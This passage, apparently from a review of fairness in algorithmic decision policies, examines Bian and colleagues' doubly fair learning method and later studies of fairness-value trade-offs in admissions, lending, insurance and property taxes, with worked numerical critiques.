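No record contains X′, so Bian and colleagues estimate it by adding the difference between the two groups' averages to a person's characteristics. This assumes that the person would be as far from the other group's average as they are from their own group's. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying the definition must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

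The choice of method can change the decision. Suppose test scores average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. Adding the difference in averages turns a score of 60 in group B into 70 in group A. Keeping the same number of standard deviations from the average turns it into 80. With a pass mark of 75, the applicant passes only under the second method. For yes-or-no characteristics, adding the difference in averages gives impossible values. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other drive red cars, a red-car driver from the first group would get a value of 0.8 in the second, although only 0 (no) and 1 (yes) are possible.

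### When exact fairness is possible

A decision-maker controls the action but not how people respond to it. Among people with the same characteristics x, changing the admission probability can move a group's average outcome anywhere between its average under rejection and its average under admission. An outcome-fair policy therefore exists exactly when the two groups' ranges overlap for every x. Bian and colleagues prove this in a different form, with separate conditions for when the groups benefit from the same action and when they benefit from opposite actions.

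A doubly fair policy must also use the same admission probability p for both groups. Let g₁ be the gap between the groups' outcomes if everyone with characteristics x is admitted, and g₀ the gap if everyone is rejected. Double fairness requires

p g₁ + (1 − p) g₀ = 0, so p = g₀/(g₀ − g₁)

This p lies between 0 and 1 exactly when the two gaps have opposite signs or one of them is zero. The table shows three possible sets of later incomes for high scorers.

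| Case | A rejected | A admitted | B rejected | B admitted | Outcome-fair policy? | Doubly fair policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 16 | 34 | Yes | Yes, p = 1/2 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 16 | 28 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 12 | 18 | No | No |

In case 2, group B has lower incomes than group A under each action. Admitting 80% of group A and everyone in group B equalises incomes at 28, but it treats people with the same score differently. In case 3, even the best outcome for group B is below the worst outcome for group A.

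In case 1, admitting half of each group by lottery gives both groups an average income of 25. This is exactly fair but not very attractive, because admission helps everybody. Admitting all of group A and 78% of group B would raise both averages to 30.

These results assume that the policy can choose an action with any probability. A linear cut-off rule, which Bian and colleagues use in their experiments, makes the same decision for everyone with the same characteristics, so it can't admit only half of them. The class of linear cut-off rules may therefore contain no doubly fair policy even when one exists.

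They also state that a doubly fair policy is unique if it exists. This is false when both gaps are zero, as in the original training programme, where gains depend only on the score. Every rule that treats equal scores equally is then doubly fair. There are also usually many doubly fair policies when there are more than two actions, because different mixtures of actions can cancel the gap.

### Fairness first, value second

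DFL first finds the Pareto fairness set, which contains every policy that no other policy beats on the two unfairness measures. It then picks the policy in this set with the highest value.

To find the set, Bian and colleagues use the lexicographic Chebyshev method. For each weight α strictly between 0 and 1, they minimise

M_α(π) = max{α Δ₁(π), (1 − α) Δ₂(π)}

and break ties by the smallest sum Δ₁ + Δ₂. The set is the union of the results over all α.

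The policy π* with the highest value in the Pareto fairness set is Pareto optimal for all three objectives. Suppose some policy π′ dominated π*.

1. If π′ were strictly better on Δ₁ or Δ₂, it would dominate π* on the two unfairness measures, since it is no worse on the other. Then π* would not be in the set.
2. So π′ has the same Δ₁ and Δ₂ as π*, and a strictly higher value. But a policy with the same unfairness as π* is also in the set, so π* would not have had the highest value there.

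Both cases lead to a contradiction.

This guarantee excludes most of the options a decision-maker might want to see. The three-objective front usually contains many policies that are slightly less fair and much more valuable, but DFL excludes them. If a doubly fair policy exists, the set contains only doubly fair policies, and value only affects the choice among them. Bian and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method finds such a policy automatically.

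Suppose that poor transport cuts the gain of group B's high scorers from 10 to 6, while everything else in the training programme stays the same. Rule P, which admits only high scorers, is then worth 40 × 10 + 15 × 6 = 490. It treats equal scores equally, so Δ₁ = 0, but outcomes among the 55 high scorers differ by 4 between the groups, so Δ₂ = 0.55 × 4² = 8.8. The only doubly fair policies, with Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0, reject every high scorer, and the best of them is to admit nobody, which is worth 0. The same holds whenever the groups' outcomes are equal under rejection but not under admission.

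### What the weights reach

The method uses zero as its reference point. Because a policy can reach zero unfairness, zero is an ideal point, and the scalarization can miss the ends of the front. For example, if the front is the line Δ₂ = 0.7 − Δ₁, the minimiser has Δ₁ = 0.7(1 − α), which is above zero for every permitted α. The claim that the union over α gives the whole Pareto fairness set is therefore slightly too strong, though setting the reference point a little below zero would fix it.

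Bian and colleagues also give an example with three policies to show that weighted sums miss part of the front. Half of the people have S = 1, 60% have X = 1, and the reward is

R = S + X + 0.4A − 0.5AS

The first policy treats people with X = 1, the second treats people with S = 1 or X = 1, and the third treats people with S = 1. Their published (action unfairness, outcome unfairness) values are (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5). With these numbers, a weighted sum would miss the second policy.

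But the third policy's outcome figure doesn't follow from the model. For people with the same X, the gap between the groups is

1 − 0.1π(1, x) − 0.4π(0, x)

The third policy treats everyone with S = 1 and nobody with S = 0, so the gap is 0.9 for every x. Its unfairness is therefore (1, 0.9), and both other policies dominate it. Those two form the front, and a weighted sum finds both. The model gives the three policies values of 1.19, 1.17 and 1.05, so the first is the most valuable, although Bian and colleagues state that the second is. The published figures are average absolute gaps. Squaring the gaps, as the definition of Δ₂ requires, changes the numbers but not the ranking. The general point about weighted sums is still right, as the example of rule Q showed.

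### Estimating the policy

With real records, the learner fits a model of the outcomes and uses it to estimate Δ₁, Δ₂ and V for any policy in the class. The algorithm then works through a grid of K weights:

1. For each weight, find the lowest attainable score M_α.
2. Among the policies with a score within κ of the lowest, find the smallest sum Δ₁ + Δ₂.
3. Among the policies that also have a sum within κ of that smallest sum, find the one with the highest value.
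4. Return the most valuable of the K policies.

The slack κ is meant to keep estimation error from excluding good policies. Bian and colleagues set it to c₀√(log n/n) for n records, with c₀ between 0.2 and 2, and use ten weights.

The slack also allows policies with higher value. In the transport example with lotteries, c₀ = 2 and perfect estimates, 100 records give κ = 0.43. The algorithm then returns a policy with a value of 363, which admits all of group B's high scorers and 68% of group A's. As the number of records grows, the value falls towards that of "admit nobody", reaching 277 with 10,000 records and 97 with a million. If lotteries are not allowed, the algorithm already returns "admit nobody" at 100 records.

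This depends on the outcome's units, because the algorithm compares Δ₂, which is in those units squared, with κ, which has no units. If the programme recorded gains in tens, they would be 1 and 0.6, and P would have Δ₂ = 0.088. That is within the slack for 100 records, so the algorithm would return P instead of "admit nobody". Anyone using the method should choose the scale of the outcome and the slack together.

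### The four theorems

The theorems bound regret, which here is the value of the best policy in the true Pareto fairness set minus the value of the estimated policy. Regret can be negative because the slack allows policies that are less fair and more valuable. The first theorem bounds regret from above and below in terms of the error in estimating value and the distance between the true and estimated sets. The distance between two policies is the largest difference in their action probabilities for any person.

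Under the second theorem, the distance between the sets is at most a constant times κ. The theorem assumes separation, meaning that a policy at distance δ from the set is worse by at least a fixed multiple of δ on M_α or on the sum Δ₁ + Δ₂.

The other two theorems give rates. For the plain measures, regret is of order

√(VC(Π)/n) + √(log n/n) + n^(−γ₁/2) + n^(−γ₂/2)

where γ₁ and γ₂ describe how quickly the models of the reward and of the fairness outcome improve with data. A correctly specified parametric model has γ = 1. A flexible model has a smaller γ, for example 1/2 with four characteristics and a twice-differentiable outcome function, and then halving its error takes sixteen times as many records. The counterfactual measures add a term √(d/n) for estimating the shifts in d characteristics, and they need the averages assumption as well as a smoothness condition. The value estimate relies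 entirely on the outcome model, without the correction in a doubly robust score, so a badly wrong model biases the result however many records there are.

The separation assumption is hard to satisfy. Two different all-or-nothing rules are always at distance 1, even if they disagree about only one type of person. Moving a linear cut-off slightly barely changes the unfairness but puts the new rule at distance 1 from the old one, so linear rules on continuous characteristics generally violate the assumption. Measuring distance by the average difference in action probabilities instead of the largest would help.

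A second difficulty is that the squared gaps make the theorems' rates too optimistic for problems with a doubly fair policy. In case 1 of the income table, an admission probability p for both groups gives Δ₂ = 64(p − 1/2)², which grows with the square of the distance from the fair policy. A slack of κ therefore allows an error in p of order √κ, not κ. Likewise, in the transport example, κ falls by a factor of about 8 between 10,000 and a million records, but the excess value falls only from 277 to 97, a factor of about 3.

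The first theorem's proof also has a gap. It needs the estimated set to contain the true one whenever κ is large enough, but this can fail. Suppose κ is 0.1 and two policies have unfairness (0, 0.5) and (0.05, 0.1), so neither dominates the other. The second policy passes the first step for every α, since its score is never above 0.1. Its sum is 0.15, so the algorithm keeps only policies with sums up to 0.25. It therefore always drops the first policy, whose sum is 0.5, even if that policy is more valuable. A larger κ loosens the limit on the sum, but it can also let in a policy that lowers the minimum sum, which tightens the limit again. In this example, the problem disappears once κ is below about 0.05.

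### Simulations

The simulations use 200 training records and 5,000 test cases, with 100 repetitions. Each person has a group, two characteristics that are higher on average in group 1, and an outcome that serves as both the reward and the fairness outcome. Among people with equal characteristics, the average outcome in group 1 is higher by 1.5 without treatment and by 0.7 with it. The gap never changes sign, so no doubly fair policy exists. Among policies that ignore the group, treating everyone gives the smallest outcome gap. The model implies a value of about 1.40 for that policy and about 1.61 for the best unrestricted rule, so fairness and value conflict here.

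All methods choose among linear cut-off rules. Bian and colleagues compare DFL with:

- a rule that maximises value alone;
- two versions of Viviano and Bradic's method, VB1 with action unfairness and VB2 with outcome unfairness;
- ADVB, which replaces the Chebyshev score in DFL with a weighted sum of the two unfairness measures.

On the plain measures, they report that DFL achieved nearly as much value as the value-maximising rule, with almost no action unfairness at the smallest slack and about as little outcome unfairness as VB2. ADVB had a lower value and more unfairness of both kinds. VB1 and VB2 did well on the measures they targeted but poorly on value. Changing the slack or the number of weights made little difference.

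The comparison with ADVB is the most informative one because ADVB differs from DFL mainly in the scalarization. Wei and Niethammer's experiments on classifiers lacked such a comparison. However, the simulations are an easy test because the value estimate uses a correctly specified outcome model and the policy class contains the best possible rule.

### Insurance and entrepreneurship data

The first application uses 18,276 Belgian motor insurance policies, of which women hold 28%. The action is to label a customer as high or low risk. The second application uses the 335 finalists for the entrepreneurship programme, of whom at most 179 can be admitted. The table gives the estimates for the plain measures.

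| Method | Insurance value | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Entrepreneurship value | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFL | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| VB1 | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| VB2 | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| ADVB | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

In the insurance data, DFL cuts both kinds of unfairness by more than four-fifths compared with the highest-value policy. Bian and colleagues describe the loss of value as modest. The loss is 0.78, about 8%, and DFL's value is much closer to the lowest in the table than to the highest. ADVB has almost the same value as DFL, with slightly less action unfairness and much more outcome unfairness.

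The insurance result is weak evidence about real pricing, because the dataset has no premiums. Bian and colleagues generated them with the formula

min(500 × coverage + 100 × claims/exposure + 20 × gender, 5000)

where exposure is the time the customer was insured. The reward is the premium minus the customer's claims, and the customer's welfare is the negative of the reward. The printed formula has no term for the risk label, which is the action that the policy chooses. Relabelling a customer would therefore change neither the premium nor the claims already made. Any estimated effect of the label must come from differences between the customers who had each label in the records, or from errors in the fitted model. The gender term adds 20 whatever the label, so it also builds in a gap that no labelling policy can remove.

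On the entrepreneurship data, the highest-value policy makes the decision depend on gender for 68% of applicants, and DFL reduces this to 9% while losing only 0.01 in value. But VB1 is fairer than DFL on both measures, so DFL's policy isn't in the Pareto fairness set that the method is supposed to search. With c₀ = 2, the setting that Bian and colleagues report for the insurance data, the slack κ is 0.26 for 335 records. The two unfairness measures of DFL's policy add up to only 0.15, so the second step could not have excluded it even if a perfectly fair policy had been available. The algorithm effectively maximised value under a loose limit on unfairness, which is probably why it did so well. With a much smaller slack, it would have had to return a policy about as fair as VB1's.

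DFL's remaining outcome unfairness of 0.06 is also larger than it looks, because it is a squared gap. Its square root is about 0.24, so men and women with the same characteristics typically differ by about 24 percentage points in their chance of working in a start-up.

DFL and ADVB are almost identical on the counterfactual measures in the entrepreneurship data. Both have a value of 0.22 and outcome unfairness of 0.07, and action unfairness is 0.09 for DFL and 0.10 for ADVB. Neither table has standard errors, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences are real.

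### Three orders of choice

DFL puts fairness first. The trade-off between value and unfairness treats the two as equals and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. Viviano and Bradic put the welfare of the groups first, and use fairness only to choose among efficient policies. In the transport example with lotteries, these three orders give very different answers:

| Order | Result | Value | Average gain, A | Average gain, B | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
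|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness first | Admit nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Welfare first | Admit all high scorers | 490 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Value against unfairness | A front with both of these and, for example, 60% of A's high scorers and all of B's | 330 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.088 | 0 |

"Admit nobody" is an extreme case of the harm that Viviano and Bradic warn fairness constraints can cause. Even the compromise with a value of 330 leaves group A worse off by 3.2 per applicant and group B no better off. Putting welfare first is easier to defend when the outcome is the welfare of the people concerned and nobody has a legal duty to equalise it, as with the scrubbers that Kim and colleagues studied.

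Putting fairness first is clearly appealing when the value belongs to someone other than the people the policy affects, such as an insurer that can give up revenue without harming its customers. Nobody then has to decide how much revenue a unit of unfairness is worth. It still doesn't protect the customers, because Δ₂ measures only the gap between groups and is zero when both groups are equally badly off.

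Viviano and Bradic suggest building action fairness into the policy class. Where the law requires action fairness, doing so combines the two orders. In the transport example, putting welfare first among policies that ignore group membership selects P, which has Δ₁ = 0 and is best for both groups.

A programme's managers can see the whole front by adding the loss of value, 490 − V, to the Chebyshev score as a third term, because the theorem that every Pareto-optimal policy has its own weights holds for any number of objectives. With a reference point of −20 for the loss, −0.1 for Δ₁ and −1 for Δ₂, and weights of 1/180, 1/0.188 and 1, the policy with a value of 330 scores 1, "admit nobody" scores 2.83 and P scores 9.8, so these weights select the first policy. Other weights select the other two. The managers then have three weights to explore instead of DFL's single α, but they can see how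 much value they lose with each step towards fairness.

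## 2021–2026: how far measured trade-offs can be trusted

A computed front shows how much value is lost to fairness in one dataset, under one pair of measures. Two well-known results on the size of this loss seem to contradict each other. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that fairness reduced accuracy very little in four public programmes. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, proved that when a policy meets any of several popular definitions of fairness, there is almost always another policy that ignores the definition and is better for everyone in a broad class of decision-makers.

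### Four programmes with almost no loss

Each programme that Rodolfa and colleagues studied could help only a fixed number of people or cases. A county in Kansas had outreach places for 500 people with mental health needs who were likely to return to jail. El Salvador's education ministry could support 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. The other two programmes were housing inspections in San Jose and a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 school projects on a crowdfunding site.

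In each case a model ranked people by risk. Precision is the share of those selected who had the need, and recall is the share of people with the need whom the programme reaches. Before any correction, recall was 50% higher for one group than another in Kansas and as much as 250% higher in El Salvador. Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own cut-off, which equalised recall while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on the next.

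Disparities shrank substantially, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of no effect because there were so few time periods. Across all the models tried on one period in Kansas, precision fell by an average of 0.0006.

They suggest that scarcity explains this. When places are few, the cut-off is high and many people in need score just above or just below it, so swapping some from one group for some from another loses little. The training programme with 40 places is an extreme case. Giving 29 places to group A's 40 high scorers and 11 to group B's 15 makes recall almost equal, at about 73%, and still earns 400, the most 40 places can earn. They expect larger losses where places are plentiful or where the model predicts much worse for one group. But when they varied the number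 of places in the Kansas data, precision was the same with and without the correction.

The study shows that equalizing recall only slightly lowered precision, the share of selected people who have a need. Because precision does not measure who gains from help, the loss in policy value could be larger or smaller.

### Why fair policies are almost always dominated

In Nilforoshan and colleagues' college admissions example, decision-makers all want more graduates and a more diverse student body, but give diversity different weights. One policy strongly dominates another if all of them prefer it. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a pool of 100,000 applicants. For every fairness definition they tried, some other policy produced both more graduates and more diversity than the best policy that met the definition.

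One of the definitions, counterfactual equalised odds, has two parts. Applicants who would graduate if admitted must have the same admission rate in every group, and so must applicants who would not graduate. The proof that this almost always leads to a dominated policy runs as follows for two groups:

1. Within a group, all the decision-makers rank applicants in the same order. An undominated policy therefore uses a cut-off for each group.
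2. The number of places and the equal rate among future graduates together fix the two cut-offs.
3. Nothing is left to adjust, so the rates among the other applicants are equal only by coincidence. Moving a few of these applicants across a cut-off breaks the equality.

"Almost always" here means that the exceptions have probability zero if there are finitely many types of applicant and their proportions are drawn from any smooth distribution. The theorem also requires the benefit of admission to vary continuously between people, so it does not cover the training programme. There, rule P admits exactly the people who would gain, so it satisfies equalised odds and has the highest value of any rule.

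Counterfactual fairness is even more restrictive in this example, because it forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Some type of applicant has the highest chance of admission, and fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of the same applicant's possible versions in the other group. The average can equal the maximum only if every version has the maximum chance. If these versions can have any score, everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

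The argument fails if changing a person's group shifts their score by a fixed amount, because a policy can then offset the shift by using a different cut-off for each group. Bian and colleagues assume such a shift when they estimate counterfactual characteristics. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard fixed shifts as the exception in practice, so the usefulness of counterfactual fairness depends heavily on an assumption that researchers cannot confirm from records.

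### How both results can hold

Rodolfa and colleagues require only equal recall. This requirement and the number of places together determine one cut-off per group, and the resulting policy can be undominated. Equalised odds adds a condition that these cut-offs generally cannot meet.

The theorem also doesn't quantify the loss. A policy is strongly dominated whether it falls short of the front by 1 graduate or by 10,000 graduates per 100,000 applicants.

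Nilforoshan and colleagues' front plots graduates against diversity, and none of their decision-makers values a fairness definition for its own sake. If unfairness were an axis, the highest-value policy with zero unfairness would be Pareto-optimal, since every policy with higher value would be less fair. For example, the lottery for 25 places is on the front of value against the admission gap, even though rule P is better for group B and no worse for group A. The theorem should persuade people who think equal rates matter only as a means to welfare. People who think equal treatment is owed regardless of its effects can accept the theorem and keep their constraint.

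### A price that changes with the model

Later work has found both large and small losses. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) corrected the predictions of several types of model across eight evaluations, five of which allowed a calculation of lost accuracy. In one of these, correction reduced the gap between groups by 96–97% for three models, but accuracy fell by 0.159 for gradient boosting, 0.148 for logistic regression and only 0.010 for a random forest. The population was the same each time, so most of that difference can't come from a trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the population. In a dataset on students, a random forest lost 0.076 in accuracy and its gap widened. Part of every loss comes from a change in the corrected model's objective, not from making its predictions fairer.

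A model far from the Pareto front can improve both value and fairness. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied US property taxes in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, using 26 million sales in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. Assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. In simulated assessments, adding information about the property usually improved accuracy, and in over 99% of cases accuracy and fairness improved together.

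The link is mostly statistical. A model with little information predicts values close to the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. If another model has a smaller squared error, the same average error and more widely spread predictions, it must also be less regressive. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a trade-off would appear once assessors had used all the useful data, but their result shows that actual assessments are far from any such limit.

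The accuracy figure may also measure the wrong thing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) re-examines COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and argues that when the variables only roughly capture what a court wants to know, lower measured accuracy need not mean the tool is worse in the way that matters.

### A front between stakeholders

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing predictive measures with the consequences for the people involved. Its framework has three parties: a decision-maker, such as a bank, that earns or loses money on each decision; the people it decides about, who also gain or lose; and a social planner, who scores the policy from the average gain in each group. The score is based on either the differences between the groups (the egalitarian version) or the gain of the worst-off group (the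 Rawlsian version, after the philosopher John Rawls). The Pareto front shows the decision-maker's utility against the planner's score.

A Pareto front that plots accuracy against a gap in predictions between groups can mislead because it ignores how much people gain or lose from each decision. One set of credit examples assigns a borrower 10 for repaying a loan, −5 for defaulting, and −1 for being rejected when they would have repaid. Suppose a bank accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. The policy satisfies equality of opportunity, because people who would repay are accepted at the same rate in each group. But if 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, the average gain is 3.4 in group A and 1.64 in group B.

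On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applications, Gupta and colleagues first found the best policies for accuracy and equality of opportunity, then evaluated them by the parties' utilities. These policies covered only a small part of the Pareto front found by optimising the utilities directly, and they were often suboptimal. The bank's loss of utility also depended heavily on the planner's idea of justice. With separate rules for men and women, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian version, but it had to lose more than a quarter to reach zero unfairness under the egalitarian one.

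Their main proposition concerns randomised policies. If the bank's and the borrowers' utilities are averages over decisions and outcomes, mixing two policies averages the utilities, and the mixture's unfairness, as an egalitarian planner measures it, is at most the average of the two policies' unfairness. They conclude that randomising improves the front exactly when the front of deterministic policies is not convex, and that it fills in the non-convex parts without creating new extremes.

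The first half of this is right, but the conclusion goes too far. In the training programme, the mixture of P and Q that closes the gap is worth 80 more than R, the best deterministic rule with no gap, so it is a new extreme of the front. Mixing can also help when the front has no dent. If the class also contained a rule at every point on the straight line from P to R, the front would be convex, but mixing P and Q would still beat it.

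Two corollaries predict when randomising helps. Under the egalitarian version, it helps if the bank gains much more from a repaid loan than it loses from a default. Under the Rawlsian version, the bank's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. The proofs state, without deriving it, that unequal gains and losses bend the Pareto front, so support for the corollaries has to come from the experiments.

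The experiments used two simulated datasets and three real ones. A network or the simulation supplied each person's probability of a good outcome. The deterministic policies accept everyone above a threshold. Under the randomised policies, the chance of acceptance rises smoothly with the probability of a good outcome. The table gives each front's hypervolume on test data, as a share of the largest possible, under the egalitarian version.

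| Data | One threshold for all | One random rule for all | Threshold per group | Random rule per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Simulated hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Using a separate rule for each group made a much bigger difference than randomising. Randomising helped most where the law or the data allowed only one rule for everyone. Under the Rawlsian version, randomising changed no figure by more than 0.02. The large gain on the German data with separate rules has no error bars, and the dataset is small.

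Gupta and colleagues took or adapted the gains and losses for the three lending datasets from earlier work. They chose the figures for hiring and sepsis themselves, partly so that a trade-off would appear. In the simulated credit data, a repaid loan earns the bank about 64 times what a default costs. The experiments therefore show how the Pareto front responds to such figures, but not how often trade-offs arise in real organisations.

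### Rules that turn away the best applicants

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, seem to contradict the case for randomising. They allowed every possible rule, including rules that use a person's group, and found that the Pareto front consists of deterministic thresholds on the probability of success, set separately for each group. The thresholds may be upper limits, so that a rule accepts people with a low probability of success and rejects those with a high one.

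Suppose a bank earns 2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.5 on a default, while the borrower gains 10 or loses 5. An applicant who repays with probability p is worth 2.5p − 0.5 to the bank and 15p − 5 to themselves. If group A is better off and the gap between the groups carries a price, every unit of group A's benefit counts against the policy. At a price of 0.25, accepting a member of group A is worthwhile when

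2.5p − 0.5 − 0.25(15p − 5) > 0

which simplifies to p < 0.6. The best rule for group A accepts people who are certain to default and rejects the most reliable borrowers, because this lowers group A's average benefit at the least cost to the bank.

Because the left side of the inequality is linear in p, it changes sign at most once, so thresholds are enough when probabilities vary continuously. Gupta and colleagues considered only thresholds that accept the people above them. Some of their gain from randomising probably came from relaxing that restriction, since a smooth curve also rejects some of the safest applicants.

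### Costs that arrive after deployment

All these fronts describe the population before anyone applies the policy. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask what happens when decisions change the population. In their lending model, a higher credit score means a higher chance of repayment, and each group has its own cut-off. The lender chooses the cut-offs that minimise

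(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is the fairness weight, between 0 and 1. In the main version, unfairness is the rejection rate of the group with more rejections. After the first round, the scores of people who repaid rise, the scores of people who defaulted fall, and the scores of rejected people fall or stay the same. The same cut-offs then apply to the new scores, and the researchers compare policies by their results in this second round.

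Their main theorem, for the Rawlsian version, concerns applicants from the disadvantaged group who are exactly at the lender's break-even point. If accepting such an applicant leaves the lender better off in the second round than rejecting them, then every weight λ below some threshold is dominated. Some larger weight would be at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for at least one of them.

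In most of the experiments, a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs 5, so a loan to someone with a 5/6 chance of repaying breaks even on average in the first round. If repaying raises that person's chance of repaying again to 0.93, the next loan earns an average of 0.93 − 0.07 × 5 = 0.58. Someone who defaults gets no second loan, so the expected gain in the second round is 5/6 × 0.58, or about 0.48. A rejected applicant earns the lender nothing in either round.

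This reasoning holds even if the lender counts both rounds, since the first loan breaks even. The lender also gains in the same way if the first loan only reveals who is reliable, without making anyone more reliable.

Valdrighi and colleagues ran experiments using credit scores of white and Black Americans, who made up 88% and 12% of the sample. They simulated 500,000 applicants and tried 200 weights. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and they varied how much repayment raised it.

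| Rise in score after repayment | Weights below this are dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants was the same at a weight of zero as at the weights in the table. The weights depend on how the researchers scaled the two objectives, so a weight of 0.19 would not carry over to another lender, but the cut-offs are easier to interpret.

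The egalitarian version, which measures the gap in rejection rates, gave the opposite result. It also closed the gap by rejecting more white applicants, whose cut-off rose to about 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. Because most applicants were white, the lender's second-round loss was lowest with no weight on fairness. Whether fairness reduces later losses thus depends on whether the chosen measure improves outcomes for one group or worsens them for the other.

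A further experiment shows how harming applicants can improve measured accuracy. In this experiment, repaying a loan left an applicant's score unchanged, but defaulting still lowered it. With more weight on fairness, the lender accepted more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their scores fell. Accuracy improved in the second round because more of these people were correctly rejected. Under a measure that counts only the lender's profits and losses on loans, no fairer policy did better.

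These lenders lose more from a default than they earn from a repaid loan, the reverse of the credit example in Gupta and colleagues. In Gupta and colleagues' own tests, randomising brought no improvement for such a lender.

### Weights of exactly 0 and 1

Valdrighi and colleagues state that every weight from 0 to 1 gives a Pareto-optimal policy. This is the usual guarantee when the weight is strictly between 0 and 1, because both objectives then have positive weight, but at 0 or 1 the minimiser may be only weakly Pareto optimal. They handle this in a footnote by choosing, among tied policies, the one that is best on the other objective.

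At a weight of 0, the assumptions make the lender's best policy unique. At a weight of 1, the egalitarian version needs the tie-breaking rule because rejecting everyone and accepting everyone both give a gap of zero. In the Rawlsian version, the minimiser is again unique, because only accepting everyone brings the higher rejection rate down to zero. On the real data, which have 200 separate scores and repayment rates that don't always rise with the score, the software applies the same rule at both weights.

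A weighted sum can miss parts of a front, but in theory not when the loss is convex, as the lender's is in the two rejection rates. A more important limitation is that the second-round comparison covers only policies that were optimal in the first round, so some other pair of cut-offs might beat them all in the second. The experiment shows that the static front contains poor choices, but it doesn't compute the front the lender should have used.

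### Who chooses the point on the front?

Before computing a Pareto front, an analyst chooses whose gains count, which gap to measure, when to measure it, and how to search for solutions. Weighted sums, caps and Chebyshev scores build priorities into the search, while other methods minimize all the objectives together and keep a list of undominated solutions. Champion (2025) argues in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* that both kinds of method reliably find Pareto-optimal solutions, so the evidence doesn't determine which to use, and analysts have to justify the choice by other values.

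Methods with priorities suit someone who knows what they want and needs one solution quickly. Methods without priorities map the whole front more evenly, give finer control, and can update the front as new data arrive. In the comparison that Champion cites, each kind did better on some parts of the front.

The claim that both are reliable is too strong, however, and the shape of the front sometimes does force the choice. No weighted sum selects rule Q, whatever the programme's values, and gradient training of a neural network may stop far from the best solution. In the same comparison, the capped method could not produce good enough fronts on non-convex problems, as Champion acknowledges in a footnote.

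Champion's wider argument doesn't depend on this claim. Philosophers disagree about whether a single statistical criterion of fairness is right, whether the choice should vary from case to case, and whether to use such criteria at all. Pareto optimality also needs an ethical justification, because a policy can be on a Pareto front and still be hard to defend. Few people would defend the bank that lends to people certain to default and turns away reliable borrowers, though its policy is on a front. Champion suggests a justification based on the claim that people subject to a prediction have not to suffer an unnecessary loss of accuracy or fairness.

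Choosing a point by the shape of the front doesn't avoid the judgement either. Champion mentions "knee" solutions, beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another, as a natural choice for someone without clear preferences. With lotteries, the training programme's front is straight, so it has no knee. If the analyst measures unfairness by the squared gap instead, the same policies form a curve on which the first 0.01 of unfairness adds 20 to value and the last 0.01 adds only 2.

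Gupta and colleagues accept that the choice is a value judgement, and reply that publishing the Pareto front makes that judgement visible. A constraint fixed in advance, or a single trained model, hides the alternatives. With the front, the bank, its customers and a regulator can argue about specific trade-offs, such as how much profit a smaller gap is worth. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute the utilities used to compute the front, and they recommend involving those affected and testing how much the results depend on those utilities.

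This reply works well for choosing a point on the front, but less well for choosing the axes. A customer who looks at a front of profit against the gap in acceptance rates can't see that a different measure would have put other policies on it. The lender and customers in Valdrighi and colleagues' work could study an accurate front, agree on a small fairness weight, and both do worse than they needed to. Publishing several fronts, with different measures and time horizons, would show more of the judgement involved in choosing the axes, but it would also make the discussion harder.

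Some conclusions require much less agreement about values. Wilms and Heitz note that in a discrimination case, a court may ask whether the organisation could have reached its goal with less inequality. Answering this requires a good estimate of the distribution of success probabilities in each group, but no weight on fairness. If the training programme admitted everyone, a court could note that the lottery for 25 places also has an admission gap of zero and is worth 80 more. The parties would still have to agree that the admission gap is the right measure, and the lottery is lawful only if the programme may take an applicant's group into account.
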